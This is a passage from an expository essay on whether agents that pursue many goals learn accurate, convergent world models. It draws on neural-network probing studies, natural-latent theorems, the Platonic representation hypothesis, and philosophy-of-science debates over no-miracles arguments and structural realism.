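| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

With two positions, the network can't fit an ellipse. Over a short interval $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,\Delta t^2,$$

so the network has to work out the acceleration $\vec a_t$, which is proportional to the force. With 100 positions it can fit the ellipse and continue along it, and this gave more accurate predictions. Both networks have a good model of the orbits, and the prediction task alone doesn't favour forces. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but this is speculation. Their table is also a warning about probes. A researcher who looked only for forces in the second network might have taken 90% as proof that it had learned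 Newton's mechanics.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks with poorer world models also do worse on new tasks. They took five types of network that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained each one further on 100 small invented tasks whose answers depended only on the board. They then checked whether each network generalized based on the board, giving the same answer after different games that led to the same position. Networks that did this better also learned to answer new questions better, such as whether black or white had more discs, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97.

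When the researchers trained some of the networks to reconstruct the board, the boards they got wrong often still had exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had kept the distinctions that mattered for the next move and lost others. What they kept was still useful. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was 96% accurate at judging which player had more discs, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

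### The same output from different insides

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose behaviour is effectively identical. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so its outputs over all inputs form a single picture. One network, which draws a skull, comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. The researchers trained a second network by the usual method of gradual error correction until it drew the same skull.

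In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and changing a single connection can alter the width of the mouth without affecting the rest of the skull. In the trained network, the two sides come together only at the final layer, and changing a connection distorts the skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation *fractured* and *entangled*, because it splits one regularity into pieces and links things that should be independent.

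On the policy-based definition of a world model, the two skull networks contain the same information, since they produce the same output for every input. They differ in how they respond to being changed, which matters for an agent that has to learn new goals. Kumar and colleagues expect the disorder to be worst when training has a single fixed objective. Picbreeder's users had no fixed target, and a user whose egg began to look like a teapot could pursue the teapot instead. But the bred network also grew gradually from simpler ones and came from a different search method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of changing goals.

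### Training on more tasks

Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, trained small transformers on between one and 16 tasks about whole numbers, such as addition and reversing digits, keeping the total amount of training the same. They then used linear probes to test for properties that were not the subject of any training task. The probes recovered 20% of the variance in models trained on one task and 37% in models trained on 16.

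In a similar test with reorderings of lists, the score rose from 21% with one task to 31% with eight, then fell to 30% with 16. An untrained network scored 21.5%, so the probes detected no gain from learning a single task.

Which tasks the network had learned mattered more than how many. Meng and colleagues gave the number networks 20 examples of a new task, subtracting one:

| Earlier training | Accuracy at subtracting one |
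|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 4 tasks | 0.3% |
| 8 tasks, including adding one | 72% |
| The same, without adding one | 17% |
| 16 tasks, including adding one | 21% |

The network with 16 tasks was trained less on each one. Doubling its training raised its score to 36%, still half the score of the network with eight tasks. These averages come from only three runs each, but they are consistent with the theory of multitask learning, in which an extra task helps only if it uses the features that a new task needs.

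Some tasks are easier to learn alongside others. Park's networks, which answered questions about the positions of cities, couldn't learn to tell whether the line between one pair of cities crosses the line between another pair when they trained on that task alone. They learned it when they also trained on any one of the other tasks at the same time.

Agents that act benefit similarly from variety. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that agents trained on more layouts, objects or task structures initially performed almost as well on new ones as they had on earlier ones. But agents could perform this well with a poor world model. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* also examines the world model, using agents that controlled a simulated arm and were trained on only four goals, all about the position of the fingertip. A new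 policy learned entirely inside the model extracted from such an agent was nearly optimal for three goals the agent had never been trained on. Among networks of different sizes, those that performed better also yielded more accurate models.

### Language models

Large language models perform a very wide range of tasks, so the argument predicts that they have unusually good world models. That doesn't mean they store each fact only once. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tracked 230 facts, such as the capital of France, through the training of two OLMo models. It tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If a model drew on a single store of facts, then once it could supply a fact in one format, it should be able to supply it in every other format it had mastered. This prediction failed in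 48% of the cases tested for the smaller model and 50% for the larger.

In related models, Elhelo and colleagues found small sets of components that each supported one fact in one format. For one model and one type of fact, disabling such a set lowered accuracy on its target by 29% to 89%, but never by more than 8% on the same fact in other formats or on other facts in the same format. Language models can therefore serve many goals partly by keeping several copies of the same information. Singh and Prakash suggested that evolution might do the same with perception.

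A model may also have the right knowledge and not apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the path of a planet and ten values of the force on it, then asked for the remaining values without saying that the values were forces. Most of the answers were poor. The models' training text covered a great deal of physics, so they more likely failed to recognise that Newton's law applied than lacked knowledge of it. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, and the test covered only five solar systems.

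Some developers now explicitly train language models to predict the effects of the models' own actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that this training improved a Qwen model's performance on multi-step tasks that involve software tools. In a smaller study, *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta and Leslie (2025) trained transformers on Rubik's Cubes. The more accurately a probe could recover the cube's state from a network, the more that network improved with later practice at solving the cube.

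However, better prediction may not cause such gains. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) describes a control experiment that rewarded some agents for matching the wrong observations. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, these agents predicted their surroundings less accurately than properly trained ones but kept much of the improvement in performance.

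## Do different agents with many goals arrive at the same concepts?

Two agents can predict the world equally well using different concepts. One frog might track a pool's salinity and temperature, while another might track their sum and difference. John Wentworth has proposed the *natural abstraction hypothesis* as a reason to expect more agreement.

A litre of pond water contains about $3\times10^{25}$ molecules, but predicting its effect on its surroundings takes only a few numbers, such as its temperature and salinity. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth generalises this into three claims: for most systems, the information that matters "far away" is much simpler than the system itself; these simple summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use; and a wide variety of other minds will learn roughly the same ones. Wentworth adds that something like this must often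 be true for science to work as it does.

The argument from many goals assumes that an agent's goals together depend on every feature that matters, but it doesn't specify which features most goals will depend on. If Wentworth's hypothesis is right, the physical world largely determines which ones they are. A frog looking for somewhere to lay eggs and a heron looking for fish want different things from a pool, but the water affects both mainly through the same few quantities. In Dalla Riva's terms, two arrangements of molecules with the same temperature and salinity have a task distance close to zero for nearly any set of goals, but a fresh pool and a salty one are far apart for many sets.

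This applies even to some strange goals. Someone who wanted to predict where one molecule would be tomorrow could do little better than use the same summaries, because countless collisions would make the other details useless by then. But a goal that depended on the molecule's current position would be an exception.

### Concepts that translate

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make part of this idea precise. Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each explains the connection between them with latent variables. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is *natural* if it meets two conditions. *Mediation* requires that $\Lambda$ explain the whole connection, so that someone who knows $\Lambda$ learns nothing about one part from the other:

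$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

*Redundancy* requires that either part alone be enough to work out $\Lambda$:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)\le\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\le\epsilon,$$

where $H(\Lambda\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains after observing $X$. In the exact case, $\epsilon$ is zero.

Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it 22 times. Let $X_1$ be the first eleven tosses and $X_2$ the last eleven. The coin's identity mediates exactly, because the two halves are correlated only through the coin. It is also almost perfectly redundant. The majority result in either half identifies the coin in all but about three cases in 10,000, and the average uncertainty about the coin after seeing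 one half is 0.0015 bits. If each half were a single toss, that uncertainty would be 0.47 bits, and the coin's identity would be far from natural.

The main theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that each agent's latent variable mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice can then be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural.

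In the coin example, suppose for simplicity that either half of the flips identifies the coin with certainty. If some value of Bob's latent variable left both coins possible, then even given that value, the first half would reveal which coin produced the second. The halves would still be correlated, so Bob's variable would fail to mediate between them. Bob's variable must therefore determine which coin it is.

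For the other direction, Bob may use a record of the first half as his latent variable, since someone who has that record learns nothing more about the second half by looking at the first. He may also use a record of the second half. Alice's variable can be a function of each record only if each half alone determines it, which is the redundancy condition. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Natural Latents* notes that the theorem must assume that Alice's variable mediates, because a constant is also a function of anything Bob might use.

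Small errors weaken the conclusion only slightly. With eleven tosses in each half, Bob's variable can leave at most about 0.003 bits of doubt about the coin. Wentworth and Lorell calculate a harder case, in which the coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. From one batch of 1,000 tosses, one can predict the majority result of another batch to within 0.058 bits on average. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits, with most of the doubt coming from coins that are nearly fair.

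Many pairs of observations have no useful natural latent variable. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be calculated from either observation alone and the two observations are independent once that quantity is known. Wentworth and Lorell expect approximate ones to be more common. In a gas at equilibrium, for example, the temperature can be estimated from any sizeable region, and distant regions are nearly independent once the temperature is known.

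The translation theorem doesn't involve goals. It starts from agents that already make the same predictions, which is roughly what the arguments from many goals conclude. Wentworth's repaired regulator theorem, for instance, shows what information a flexible agent must store, but not what form that information must take. The translation theorem narrows the possible forms by identifying variables that every agent's explanation must contain. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, a post that gives much the same argument, mentions the further assumption that the two agents' latent variables are related only through the data.

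But an agent can contain a variable without having a concept of it. If Bob stores the first eleven tosses, anyone could work out the coin from his record, though Bob may never have thought about coins. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, as an intuition rather than a theorem, that agents with limited capacity will tend to use natural latent variables because these are the smallest ones that mediate.

### Fewer representations for more tasks

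Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained for different purposes, on data as different as pictures and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for a few of them, so networks that learn more tasks have fewer to choose from. This is a version of the argument from many goals. They also argue that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and that networks tend to learn simple solutions.

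Even if adding tasks rules out some representations, more than one may remain, because the new tasks may not depend on any new features, and a relabelled representation works as well as the original.

Huh and colleagues also prove a convergence result for an idealised world in which every event corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one caption. They consider networks that learn to tell which items tend to occur close together. The similarity that such a network assigns to items $a$ and $b$ is, up to a constant,

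$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

If two colours each appear in 10% of scenes and together in 5%, they occur together five times as often as they would by chance. Their similarity is therefore $\log 5\approx1.6$, whether the network learns from pictures or from captions. Real captions leave out much of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't cover such captions.

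Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that could do more tasks also resembled one another more. They then compared vision networks with language networks, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures whose representations in the vision network were most similar to it, and the ten captions whose representations in the language network were most similar to that picture's caption. The score is the average overlap between the two lists. Better language networks had higher scores with vision networks, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether the rest was noise or real differences between the networks.

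### How the evidence has held up

Part of the apparent convergence came from how similarity was measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that several standard measures give higher scores to larger networks even when their representations are unrelated. Wider networks have more internal variables, which raises the similarity expected by chance. Depth also raises scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so the best match between the deeper pair tends to score higher by chance.

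Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling which caption belonged to which picture and measuring how high the scores still were. After the correction, the trend largely disappeared from measures that compare the overall layout of two representations. The same items were still close neighbours in different networks, but the distances between them did not match.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers linked all the items in each representation by the shortest possible network of connections, then counted the connections that two representations shared. This agreement also remained after the correction and generally grew with the size of the neural networks. When the lengths of the shared connections also had to match, agreement fell and the trend flattened.

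A more damaging result concerns the number of items. With only about a thousand pictures to choose from, two networks may pick the same neighbours because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far larger collections:

| Items to choose from | Overlap of ten nearest | Same single nearest item |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 13.5% | 5.8% |
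| 15 million | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Even the lower scores are thousands of times chance level. But pairs of vision networks, and pairs of language networks, still agreed strongly in the larger collections, so the drop in agreement between vision and language isn't just a result of having more items. Given a picture of a car, a vision network may match it to another car in the same position, while a language network, given the caption, may match it to another mention of the same model. When Koepke and colleagues compared much broader neighbourhoods, containing 1% of the items, agreement between vision and language stayed steady as the collection grew.

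They also checked whether stronger language models have continued to move closer to vision models. Recent models' agreement with vision models levelled off when they measured strength by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but the trend partly continued when they used skill at predicting ordinary text instead. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to 100–250 words.

Vision and language networks therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. This is roughly what the theory of shared representations predicts, since tasks seldom require particular distances between an agent's internal states. The results give less support to the idea that networks converge on a single representation.

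### When similar behaviour implies similar insides

Nayebi derives a kind of convergence from low regret. After each history, a test outcome counts as likely if its probability is above one half by some margin, unlikely if it is below one half by that margin, and too close to call otherwise. Suppose the margin is 25 percentage points and the only test is whether a push opens a door. Success is then likely after histories that give it an 80% or 90% chance, and unlikely after one that gives it a 20% chance. By the earlier result on memory, two agents that face the same tests with vanishingly small regret must both remember the difference between the "likely" and "unlikely" histories. If neither remembers any other differences, their memories are identical except for how the memory states are labelled.

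The last condition matters because an agent with spare memory could also remember the weather. The corollary also requires that, whenever two histories are classified differently, some test be likely after one and unlikely after the other. If the door is the only test, a history that gives it a 55% chance of opening breaks this rule. That history is classified as too close to call, but the best bet is the same as after a history that gives the door an 80% chance. Finally, both agents must face the same tests, so the corollary doesn't explain why agents with different goals would share concepts.

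Another approach leaves goals out and compares agents by the predictions their models make. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) treats a world model as a *transducer*, a machine with hidden states. After each action, the machine produces an output and moves to a new state, according to fixed probabilities. One simple transducer alternates between outputting 0 and 1, and pauses the sequence whenever it receives the action "stay". It needs only two states, but a machine with four states can behave identically, and merging those four states in pairs gives the two-state machine.

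If every machine with the same behaviour could be simplified to the same smallest machine, agents with the same predictions would have a common core. Earlier work had shown that this fails for transducers in general but holds for two special kinds. Cifuentes asks what happens when the behaviour of two machines is only similar, as one would expect of networks with slightly different training data:

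| Kind of transducer | Do similar predictions imply similar minimal models? |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | No, even for some simple behaviours |
| Linear (states are vectors, updated by linear functions) | Yes, if the behaviour needs only finitely many dimensions and the difference is small enough |
| Predictive (states hold no information about the future beyond what the history supplies) | Yes, if there are clear gaps between the states' predictions and the two machines agree closely after every possible history, however rare |

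For linear models, the difference between the minimal models is at most proportional to the difference in behaviour. But two minimal linear models of the same behaviour may still use different coordinates. For example, one agent could represent salinity and temperature, while another represents their sum and difference.

The results apply to neural networks only if the networks contain models of these kinds. Cifuentes cites experiments that found structure of the predictive kind in transformers, but knows of none that has found the linear kind.

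### Agents with different goals and senses

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood argues that systems share concepts almost entirely because they are alike, rather than because the world divides up naturally. For example, an agent with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue. An agent with plenty of memory may store what to do in every case, while one with less would need a general rule.

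Harwood isolates the effect of goals with a game in which players can turn pixels black or white on a six-by-six board. Player A scores for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. Player B scores for black pixels in the central four-by-four square and white pixels around the rim. If both must use short programs to play, A will probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B "centre" and "rim", although they see the same board and have the same abilities.

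The game also shows how more goals could bring concepts together. A player who might be given either goal would need to distinguish four groups of pixels:

| Group | Pixels | Colour for A's goal | Colour for B's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top centre | 8 | Black | Black |
| Top rim | 10 | Black | White |
| Bottom centre | 8 | White | Black |
| Bottom rim | 10 | White | White |

But the game is a poor test of Wentworth's hypothesis. Each round starts with a random board, and the pixels don't affect one another, so one part of the board gives no information about the rest. The only natural latent variable between two parts is therefore a constant, and the players' concepts can come only from their goals.

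One commenter on Harwood's post accepts that it would be a problem for the hypothesis if agents with different goals failed to converge, but only if they had fairly general abilities. On this view, any environment has a discrete set of natural concepts, and a narrow agent uses some of them while a general one needs nearly all. Different senses make convergence harder but don't prevent it, since people learned to use the concepts of infrared and radio waves without seeing either. An agent could in principle avoid natural concepts by simulating every particle, but this would take vastly more computation. Another commenter points out that if A and B shared a board, each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves.

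These replies make the hypothesis depend on agents having many goals, or at least broad abilities. They also make it harder to refute, because a defender can say that any agent lacking a supposedly natural concept isn't general enough. Harwood reports a suggestion from Alex Altair that would be easier to test: small changes in an agent's goals should change its concepts only slightly, and only extremely different goals should change them a lot. Harwood knew of no attempts to measure this.

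### Shared sources and shared errors

Even where concepts converge, the world may not be the cause. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that training a system on pictures with English captions strongly favours the concepts of English speakers, because these help it predict the captions. Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data would be enough to make vision and language networks agree on broad categories. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to make AI systems resemble people, and that using the same computer hardware favours similar designs.

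*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a weaker view, based on an analogy with evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors but evolved similar shapes because they faced similar pressures in the water. Minds may arrive at the same concepts when they learn in similar environments under similar pressures. The convergence would be real and useful, but it could disappear if the architecture or the training changed. This view fits the present evidence better than the idea of a single endpoint, since almost all the networks researchers have compared learned from data that people produced or selected.

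Agreement also does not guarantee accuracy. Most people see the two equal lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion as unequal because they have similar visual systems. The translation theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, but those predictions need not be correct. If both learned about the coins from a clerk who often wrote "heads" for "tails", they could share a concept of each coin and be wrong in the same way about how often it lands heads. Huh and colleagues expect larger networks to become more accurate about reality only if their training data are sufficiently complete and varied. Otherwise, they expect the networks to reproduce the biases in the data more faithfully.

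## Is success in many applications evidence that a theory is approximately true?

If Alice and Bob learned about the coins from the same unreliable clerk, comparing their beliefs won't reveal their mistake, but betting on the coins soon will. Many philosophers of science similarly argue that, although a false theory may do one job well by luck, a theory that succeeds in many different applications is probably close to the truth. In this argument, a theory's applications correspond to an agent's goals.

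The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell called this kind of support *consilience*. It occurs when a theory that explains one class of facts turns out to explain a quite different class as well. For example, Newton's law of gravitation explained both the orbits of the planets and the slow wobble of the Earth's axis. *Whewell on Inductive Reasoning* reproduces an 1840 passage in which he lists consilience among the "characters of truth", along with successful prediction and increasing simplicity.

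The best-known modern version is the *no-miracles argument* for scientific realism, the view that our best theories are approximately true, even in their claims about things nobody can observe. *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* quotes Hilary Putnam's 1975 claim that realism is "the only philosophy that does not make the success of science a miracle".

### Five successes in numbers

Suppose that a true theory succeeds in each application with probability 0.95, since calculations and instruments sometimes go wrong, and that a false one succeeds with probability 0.3. One success then favours truth by 0.95 to 0.3, or about 3 to 1. Five independent successes favour it by

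$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.3}\right)^5 \approx 318 \text{ to } 1.$$

But if the five applications either all succeed or all fail, the last four successes add no evidence and the ratio stays at about 3 to 1. Tide tables for five neighbouring harbours might succeed or fail together, because they all depend on nearly the same calculation. Whewell was therefore right to ask for different classes of facts.

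A success is also weaker evidence if the theory was built to produce it. As Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) explain in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, a theory is usually said to *accommodate* a fact if someone built it to fit that fact, and to *predict* the fact otherwise, even if the fact was already known. General relativity predicted how much the Sun bends starlight, and the agreement would have counted for less if Einstein had adjusted the theory to produce it. Someone who keeps adjusting a theory until it fits will get a fit whether the theory is true or false, so the ratio for that success is close to 1. If three of the five successes were of this kind, the total would fall from 318 to about 10.

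Even 318 to 1 may not make the theory probable. Suppose that only one in 1,000 of the theories scientists might propose is true. Out of 100,000 such theories, the numbers that pass five independent tests are:

| | Theories | Pass all five |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100 | 77 |
| False | 99,900 | 243 |

A theory that passes has a 24% chance of being true. If a theory must pass either all the tests or none, the chance is only 0.3%. Colin Howson and others have raised this *base-rate objection* against the no-miracles argument. Even if false theories rarely succeed, many successful theories could be false if true theories are rare. Realists can't just assume that true theories are common, because their opponents deny it.

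Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann reply that we can count a field's successful theories, even though we can't count its true ones. If 2% of a field's theories pass all five tests, and only 0.24% of false ones would, then about 2.3% of the theories must be true. A theory that passes has an 88% chance of being true. However, this result is very sensitive to how often false theories succeed. If they pass each test with probability 0.45 instead of 0.3, the chance drops from 88% to 8%. Sprenger (2015), in *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, also finds that the argument's strength depends on the discipline and on how stable its theories are.

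### False theories that worked

History provides some evidence about how often false theories succeed. In 1981 Larry Laudan published a list of once-successful theories that scientists now reject. It includes the theories that imbalances of bodily humours cause disease, that burning releases phlogiston, that heat is a fluid called caloric, and that light is a vibration in an all-pervading ether. Critics of realism conclude from such cases that we should expect today's successful theories to be false too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes this argument, which is known as the *pessimistic induction*.

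Realists usually answer that many of these theories never predicted anything surprising. This removes the humours from the list, but not the ether. In 1818 Siméon Poisson worked out that Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light predicted a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow. Poisson thought this absurd and took it as an objection to the theory, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

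A list of successful false theories can't by itself show that success is poor evidence. In the example with 100,000 theories, 243 false ones pass every test, even though passing them all favours truth by 318 to 1. To estimate how strong the evidence is, Laudan would also need to know how many false theories had failed. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender have pointed out that the pessimistic induction and the no-miracles argument both leave out base rates.

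The list is stronger evidence against the assumption that a false theory's successes are independent. Fresnel was wrong about the ether but right that light behaves like a wave, and this one correct idea accounts for many of his theory's successes. A theory that is false as a whole can therefore keep succeeding wherever only its correct part matters.

### Explaining success by selection

Bas van Fraassen thinks the success of scientific theories is no miracle. Scientists abandon theories that fail, so those that survive are bound to be successful. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he compares this to a mouse that runs from a cat. A Darwinian can explain the mouse's behavior by saying that mice that didn't run left no descendants, without appealing to the mouse's correct perception of the cat as an enemy. Hoffman's interface theory likewise explains successful perception by selection for usefulness,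 without supposing that percepts are true.

Selection is an incomplete explanation in both cases. Jarrett Leplin points out that the Wimbledon finalists are great players because the tournament eliminates everyone else, but that this doesn't explain why any particular finalist plays so well. In the numerical example, a false theory that has survived five tests has only a 30% chance of passing a sixth, while a true one has a 95% chance. Selection can explain why a theory has passed every test so far, but a theory that had passed only by luck would soon fail in a new application. Similarly, natural selection explains why the frog's percepts suit its ancestors' goals, but not why they would suit a goal no frog has had before.

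Van Fraassen's better answer is that a theory can be right about everything observable and wrong about what lies behind it. His *constructive empiricism* therefore says science aims for theories that are right about what we can observe. Such a theory passes every test as often as a true one does, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for each success and $1^5 = 1$ for five. The same limit applies to agents, whose goals may leave some differences untested. Varied success can therefore be strong evidence that a theory is accurate about whatever its applications depend on, but it doesn't distinguish between theories that agree about all of those things.

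### What survived from Fresnel to Maxwell

In 1989, John Worrall defended *structural realism* as a way to accommodate both the no-miracles argument and the pessimistic induction, and so to have "the best of both worlds" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Structural Realism*). On this view, successful theories tend to be right about the relations between things, even when they are wrong about what the things are.

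Worrall's main example is the move from Fresnel's theory of light to James Clerk Maxwell's. Fresnel worked out how much light a surface such as glass reflects. If a ray arrives at an angle $i$ from the perpendicular and continues into the glass at an angle $r$, then for one direction of polarisation, and leaving aside the sign,

$$\frac{R}{I} = \frac{\sin(i-r)}{\sin(i+r)},$$

where $I$ and $R$ are the amplitudes of the incoming and reflected waves. At 45 degrees, with ordinary glass, $r$ is about 28 degrees and the ratio is 0.30. Brightness is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the glass reflects about 9% of the light.

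Maxwell's theory contains the same equation and gives the same 9%. For Fresnel, the amplitudes measured how far the particles of an elastic ether swing from side to side. In Maxwell's theory, as physicists now understand it, the amplitudes are electric field strengths, and there is no ether. On Worrall's account, Fresnel's success is no miracle because Fresnel had the relations right.

The example is unusually neat, since old equations more often survive only as approximations, as Worrall acknowledges. Newton's equations, for instance, approximate Einstein's when speeds are low and gravity is weak. If structural realists decide which parts of a theory were "structure" only after seeing which parts survived, their view will fit any past case but give us no way to tell which parts of present theories to believe.

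### Newman's objection

In the 1920s, Bertrand Russell defended a version of the view that we can know only the structure of the world. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that someone who knew only this would know almost nothing.

Suppose a frog sees three shades of grey, and we claim only that three things in the world stand in some relation with the same structure as "lighter than". Any three pebbles satisfy this claim. We can put them in a row and define a relation that holds between the first and second, the first and third, and the second and third. This relation has the required structure, although it is only a list of pairs that we made up. We have therefore claimed only that the world contains at least three things.

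To say something about water, we have to specify that the relation is "less salty than". Three kinds of pool can be ordered in six ways, and only one goes from least to most salty. But someone who knows which relation it is knows more than structure. Votsis replies in *Is Structure Not Enough?* that this charge of triviality doesn't show that structural claims are uninformative, and that such claims may be the most we can hope for.

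Fresnel's equation partly escapes Newman's objection, because it relates angles and brightnesses that anyone can measure. The objection still applies to the claim that something unobserved has the amplitudes $I$ and $R$. Comparisons between neural networks also need a link to something outside the representations. They are informative because researchers specify which picture goes with which caption. By shuffling the captions, Gröger and colleagues measured how similar two representations look without that pairing.

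### Truth as success whatever the agent wants

Another way to link an agent's internal states to the world is through its actions. Frank Ramsey suggested in "Facts and Propositions" (1927) that a belief is true when the actions that make it up are useful. In 1990, J. T. Whyte developed this idea into *success semantics*, which holds that a belief's truth condition is whatever would guarantee that the actions it leads to succeed, no matter what the agent wants.

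Suppose that an internal state leads a hungry frog to hunt in a pool and a frog that is ready to lay to move on:

| The frog wants to | So it | This succeeds if the pool is |
|---|---|---|
| Feed | Hunts here | Fresh |
| Lay eggs | Moves on | Fresh or very salty |

If the frog only laid eggs, the state would mean "fresh or very salty". Once the frog also feeds, only fresh water guarantees success for both desires, so the state means "fresh". On this theory, having more goals makes a belief's content more precise.

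It also links truth to success by definition, so a belief that would satisfy every possible desire is automatically true. But we only see agents act on a few desires, so their actual success is evidence that a belief is true but doesn't prove it.

A more serious difficulty is that actions depend on several beliefs, and errors can cancel. A frog might mistake a fresh pool for a very salty one and also think that larvae live in very salty water. It will hunt there and eat well, and it will rightly move on when it wants to lay eggs. The mistake leads to failure only when the frog has a third goal, such as soaking its skin in fresh water, and avoids the pool. More goals make it harder for errors to keep cancelling, but they don't show which belief caused a failure. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) argues that revised versions of success semantics leave its main problems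 unsolved.

### A no-miracles argument for neural networks

Darrell Rowbottom and colleagues have adapted the no-miracles argument to AI. They argue that a network such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, would be unlikely to succeed so often if it didn't represent its subject accurately. Someone might object that training explains this success. They answer much as Leplin does, arguing that training explains only how the network got its connections. A copy that appeared from nowhere would work just as well, and we would still want to know why.

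It is debatable whether a network represents anything. Kieval argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (2026) that networks with generic designs and few theoretical constraints don't meet the conditions for scientific representation. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel avoid the dispute in *Explaining AI's successes* (2026) by arguing only for "quasi-representations", which would count as representations if they were also *about* something. This claim is weaker and so easier to defend. They apply it to GraphCast, a weather-forecasting network.

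Pizzochero and Ratti think even this version fails, because most of what a trained network gets right is closer to accommodation than to prediction. They trained a network to detect breast cancer in images of lymph-node tissue from one Dutch hospital, then tested it on images from another hospital that stained its slides differently. Given one cancerous and one healthy sample, the network gave the cancerous one a higher cancer score 98% of the time for new slides from the first hospital and 94% of the time for slides from the second.

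They then measured how far each of the second hospital's images lay from the ten most similar training images in the network's internal representation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network tended to be right about images closer to its training images, with a median distance of 0.11 for those it classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. For ESM-2, a much larger network that fills in gaps in protein sequences, the median distance was 0.17 for correct answers on proteins added to a database about five years after its training data ended.

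Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that realists face a dilemma. If only genuine predictions count as success, networks rarely succeed. If success on unfamiliar data is enough, training explains it, so realists can't argue that it would be a miracle without approximate truth.

But the distances they measured come from the network itself. A network that had found the right pattern, by learning to ignore stains and look for cancer, would also place the second hospital's images close to the first's. Training at one hospital explains success at another only if the network has learned something the two have in common, which is roughly what the realist wanted to show.

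A network that relied on the first hospital's stain would do well on that hospital's slides anyway, so success there is hardly evidence. It would probably do badly at the second hospital, so success there is strong evidence. Pizzochero and Ratti accept this much, and say that our confidence in a network should come from tests under changed conditions. Near-perfect results on the original task can't replace such tests, because the orbit-predicting network achieved them without applying Newton's law.

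### Do models of matter converge on the truth?

Scientific foundation models are a good test case, because researchers train them on large bodies of scientific data and then use them for many purposes. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Models that take in chemical formulas written as text represented small molecules in similar ways to models that take in the positions of atoms. Among models that predict the energies of materials, the more accurate ones had representations more like those of the best model. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that the models are learning "a common underlying representation of physical reality".

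One exception supports the idea that breadth matters. A model called MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented them differently from the other good models. On a more varied set of molecules, it did much worse than the model that the others resembled.

However, the models also agreed where they were wrong. When models trained mainly on materials were given large molecules unlike their training data, nearly all of them performed badly, yet they represented almost the same information. On these molecules, the similarity between two models depended mostly on their architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models were more similar to one another before any training (0.86 on a standard measure) than afterwards (0.61). As with Alice and Bob, agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right if they have the same reason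 to be wrong.

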